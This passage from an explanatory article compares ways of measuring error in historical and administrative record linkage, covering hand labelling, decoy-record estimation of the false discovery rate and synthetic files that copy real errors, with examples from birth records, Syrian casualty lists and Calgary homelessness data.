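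Bailey and colleagues also ran the methods on records of Union Army veterans, where the error rates were 10 to 24 per cent, and on a synthetic file with invented errors, where they were 11 to 33 per cent. The same methods did best each time, but the error rates differed, and the researchers caution against applying their figures to other data. The two methods that weigh differences in name and age together, Feigenbaum's and that of Abramitzky and colleagues, improved most on the synthetic file. The researchers suggest that these methods are good at recognising the simple simulated errors. Testing them only on the synthetic file would have overestimated how well they perform on the birth certificates.

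False links can change the conclusions of a study. Economists measure social mobility by how closely sons' incomes follow their fathers'. If a linkage method confuses one man with another, the incomes it pairs are largely unrelated, and society looks more mobile than it was. In a case study, Bailey and colleagues found that linking problems weakened the measured relationship by up to 29 per cent. Once they removed the false links, the estimates from different methods were statistically indistinguishable.

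*Automated Linking of Historical Data*, a competing evaluation, is more favourable, reporting that several automated methods have false positive rates below 5 per cent and that people tend to link more records than the conservative algorithms do. Both evaluations find that a method can reduce its errors by making fewer links, so part of the dispute is about which settings represent normal practice. The rest is harder to settle because each evaluation uses its own records and its own standard for which links are correct. A historian with a new pair of files would do better to label a few hundred links from those files than to choose between the two published ranges of error rates.

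### The case against hand labelling

In their reply to Murray, Tancredi and colleagues explained their reservations about hand labelling. They wrote that even experts find it very hard and that many pairs in human rights data are truly ambiguous. Researchers could also construct labels that favour their own model, and a journal's reviewers would struggle to notice. For Syria, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group had already matched records intensively by hand, but its labels do not map easily onto the public lists, and the private data are too sensitive to share.

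Letting reviewers answer "unsure" addresses much of the worry about ambiguity, because the analyst can then report a range. If reviewers of 200 links find 6 errors and cannot decide about another 10, the error rate in the sample is between 3 and 8 per cent, before allowing for sampling error. Using several reviewers also helps, because it shows how often experts disagree. Neither measure helps when every reviewer makes the same mistake, for example by taking two brothers for one man. Only outside evidence, such as a family member's testimony or the genealogical sources in the Brigham Young check, could correct that.

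Blinding prevents reviewers from favouring a method, because they don't know which links it made. But the researchers could still choose pairs that suit their model, so they also need to draw the sample at random and publish how they did it.

When data are too sensitive to share, people who already have access can do the labelling and release only the results. In the Calgary study, staff at the Calgary Homeless Foundation saw the real names and birthdays and decided which profiles matched. The researchers received these decisions, the number of characters by which the matched entries differed, and scrambled versions of the names and dates that a program could still compare for similarity. For Syria, the group that holds the private data could in principle check a sample of links in the same way, though someone would first have to connect the public records to the private ones.

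Tancredi and colleagues also asked whether it would be better to leave the model unsupervised and use its own estimates of uncertainty. Murray had already replied in his comment that model-based error rates "are only as good as the model". Later tests on data with known identities support him.

### Adding invented records to a real file

Those tests come from Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025), in *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, who estimate the FDR without labels. They borrowed the idea from the study of proteins, where researchers search for decoys alongside real molecules. Suppose an analyst wants to link a small file to a larger one. A program learns what the records in the larger file look like and generates new ones, about a tenth as many. The analyst adds them to the larger file and runs the linkage as usual. An invented person cannot match anybody, so every link to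 one is false. The estimate is

FDR = (F × N / S) / L,

where F is the number of links to invented records, S the number of invented records, N the number of real records in the larger file, and L the number of links between real records. With 10,000 real records and 1,000 invented ones, 30 links to invented people suggest 300 false links among the real ones. If the method made 4,000 real links, the FDR is 7.5 per cent. The authors advise repeating this several times with new invented records.

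They tested the idea on an Italian household survey and an American survey of elderly people, both of which have identifiers that reveal the true matches. They used three linkage methods, two of which can also estimate their own FDR from the match probabilities they assign.

| Survey and method | True FDR | Estimate from invented records | Method's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, BRL | 23% | 20% | – |
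| Italian, FastLink | 70% | 64% | 13% |
| Italian, FlexRL | 42% | 43% | 32% |
| American, FastLink | 49% | 63% | 35% |
| American, FlexRL | 10% | 8% | 29% |

The error rates are so high because the surveys contain no names, only details such as sex, year of birth and region. On the Italian data, FastLink estimated that about one link in eight was wrong, when more than two in three were. The estimates from invented records missed the true FDR by about 15 per cent of its value on average. For BRL in northern Italy, however, the estimate was about 17 per cent and the true FDR was 7 per cent.

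The estimate is sound only if a real person with no true match and an invented person are equally likely to be falsely linked. This is doubtful for lists of war deaths. Many of the most likely false links in these lists are between relatives who died together, and a program that generates people independently will seldom produce a brother for a particular victim, so the estimated FDR would be too low. The procedure also assumes that neither file contains duplicates, so it can't be used on the Syrian lists as they stand.

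Robach and colleagues then applied the procedure to Dutch birth records, in which researchers had been linking siblings for years without a way to check the results. All three methods had an estimated false discovery rate of 1 per cent or less, and each linked about 65 per cent of the records in the smaller file. The procedure cannot measure how many of the unlinked records had a match that was missed, because invented records reveal only false links.

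### Copying the errors of the real data

To estimate missed matches as well, researchers can build a synthetic file whose errors imitate those in the target data. Messier and colleagues did this for Calgary with their 4,750 invented people. For each duplicate, they drew one of the observed combinations of errors, such as a surname that differs by five letters while every other field is correct, and changed that many characters at random. This produced 16,058 profiles with known identities. Because they drew the errors in all five fields together, the file also preserves any tendency for several fields to be wrong at once.

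Even so, the synthetic and real data favoured different methods. A small neural network had the best F1 score on the synthetic pairs (92.8, against 91.4 for the 0.70 threshold), but the threshold did better on the hand-labelled pairs (97.4 against 96.2). The differences are small, and the two tests were not equally hard, since the synthetic file had about 4,050 non-matches per match and the labelled data had 276. The kind of error may also matter, because shortening Geoffrey to Geoff removes the last three letters, whereas the synthetic file might change any three.

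The R package sdglinkage offers a more general version of this approach. According to RDocumentation, the package compares a real file with a correct version of the same records to find which errors occur and how they depend on other variables. It then generates a clean file and copies of it that contain errors. If the original records with errors are not available, a user can supply error statistics instead and specify which errors tend to occur together.

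Both approaches need some knowledge of the real errors. The Calgary team had 775 labelled matches, and sdglinkage needs either a correct file or published error rates. If the labels come from a search for similar records, as they did in Calgary, the synthetic file will also lack the drastic changes that the search missed. A method's false negative rate on that file will then probably be too low. An analyst with no labels would have to guess the error rates, but could generate several files with different rates to see whether the same method performs best on each.
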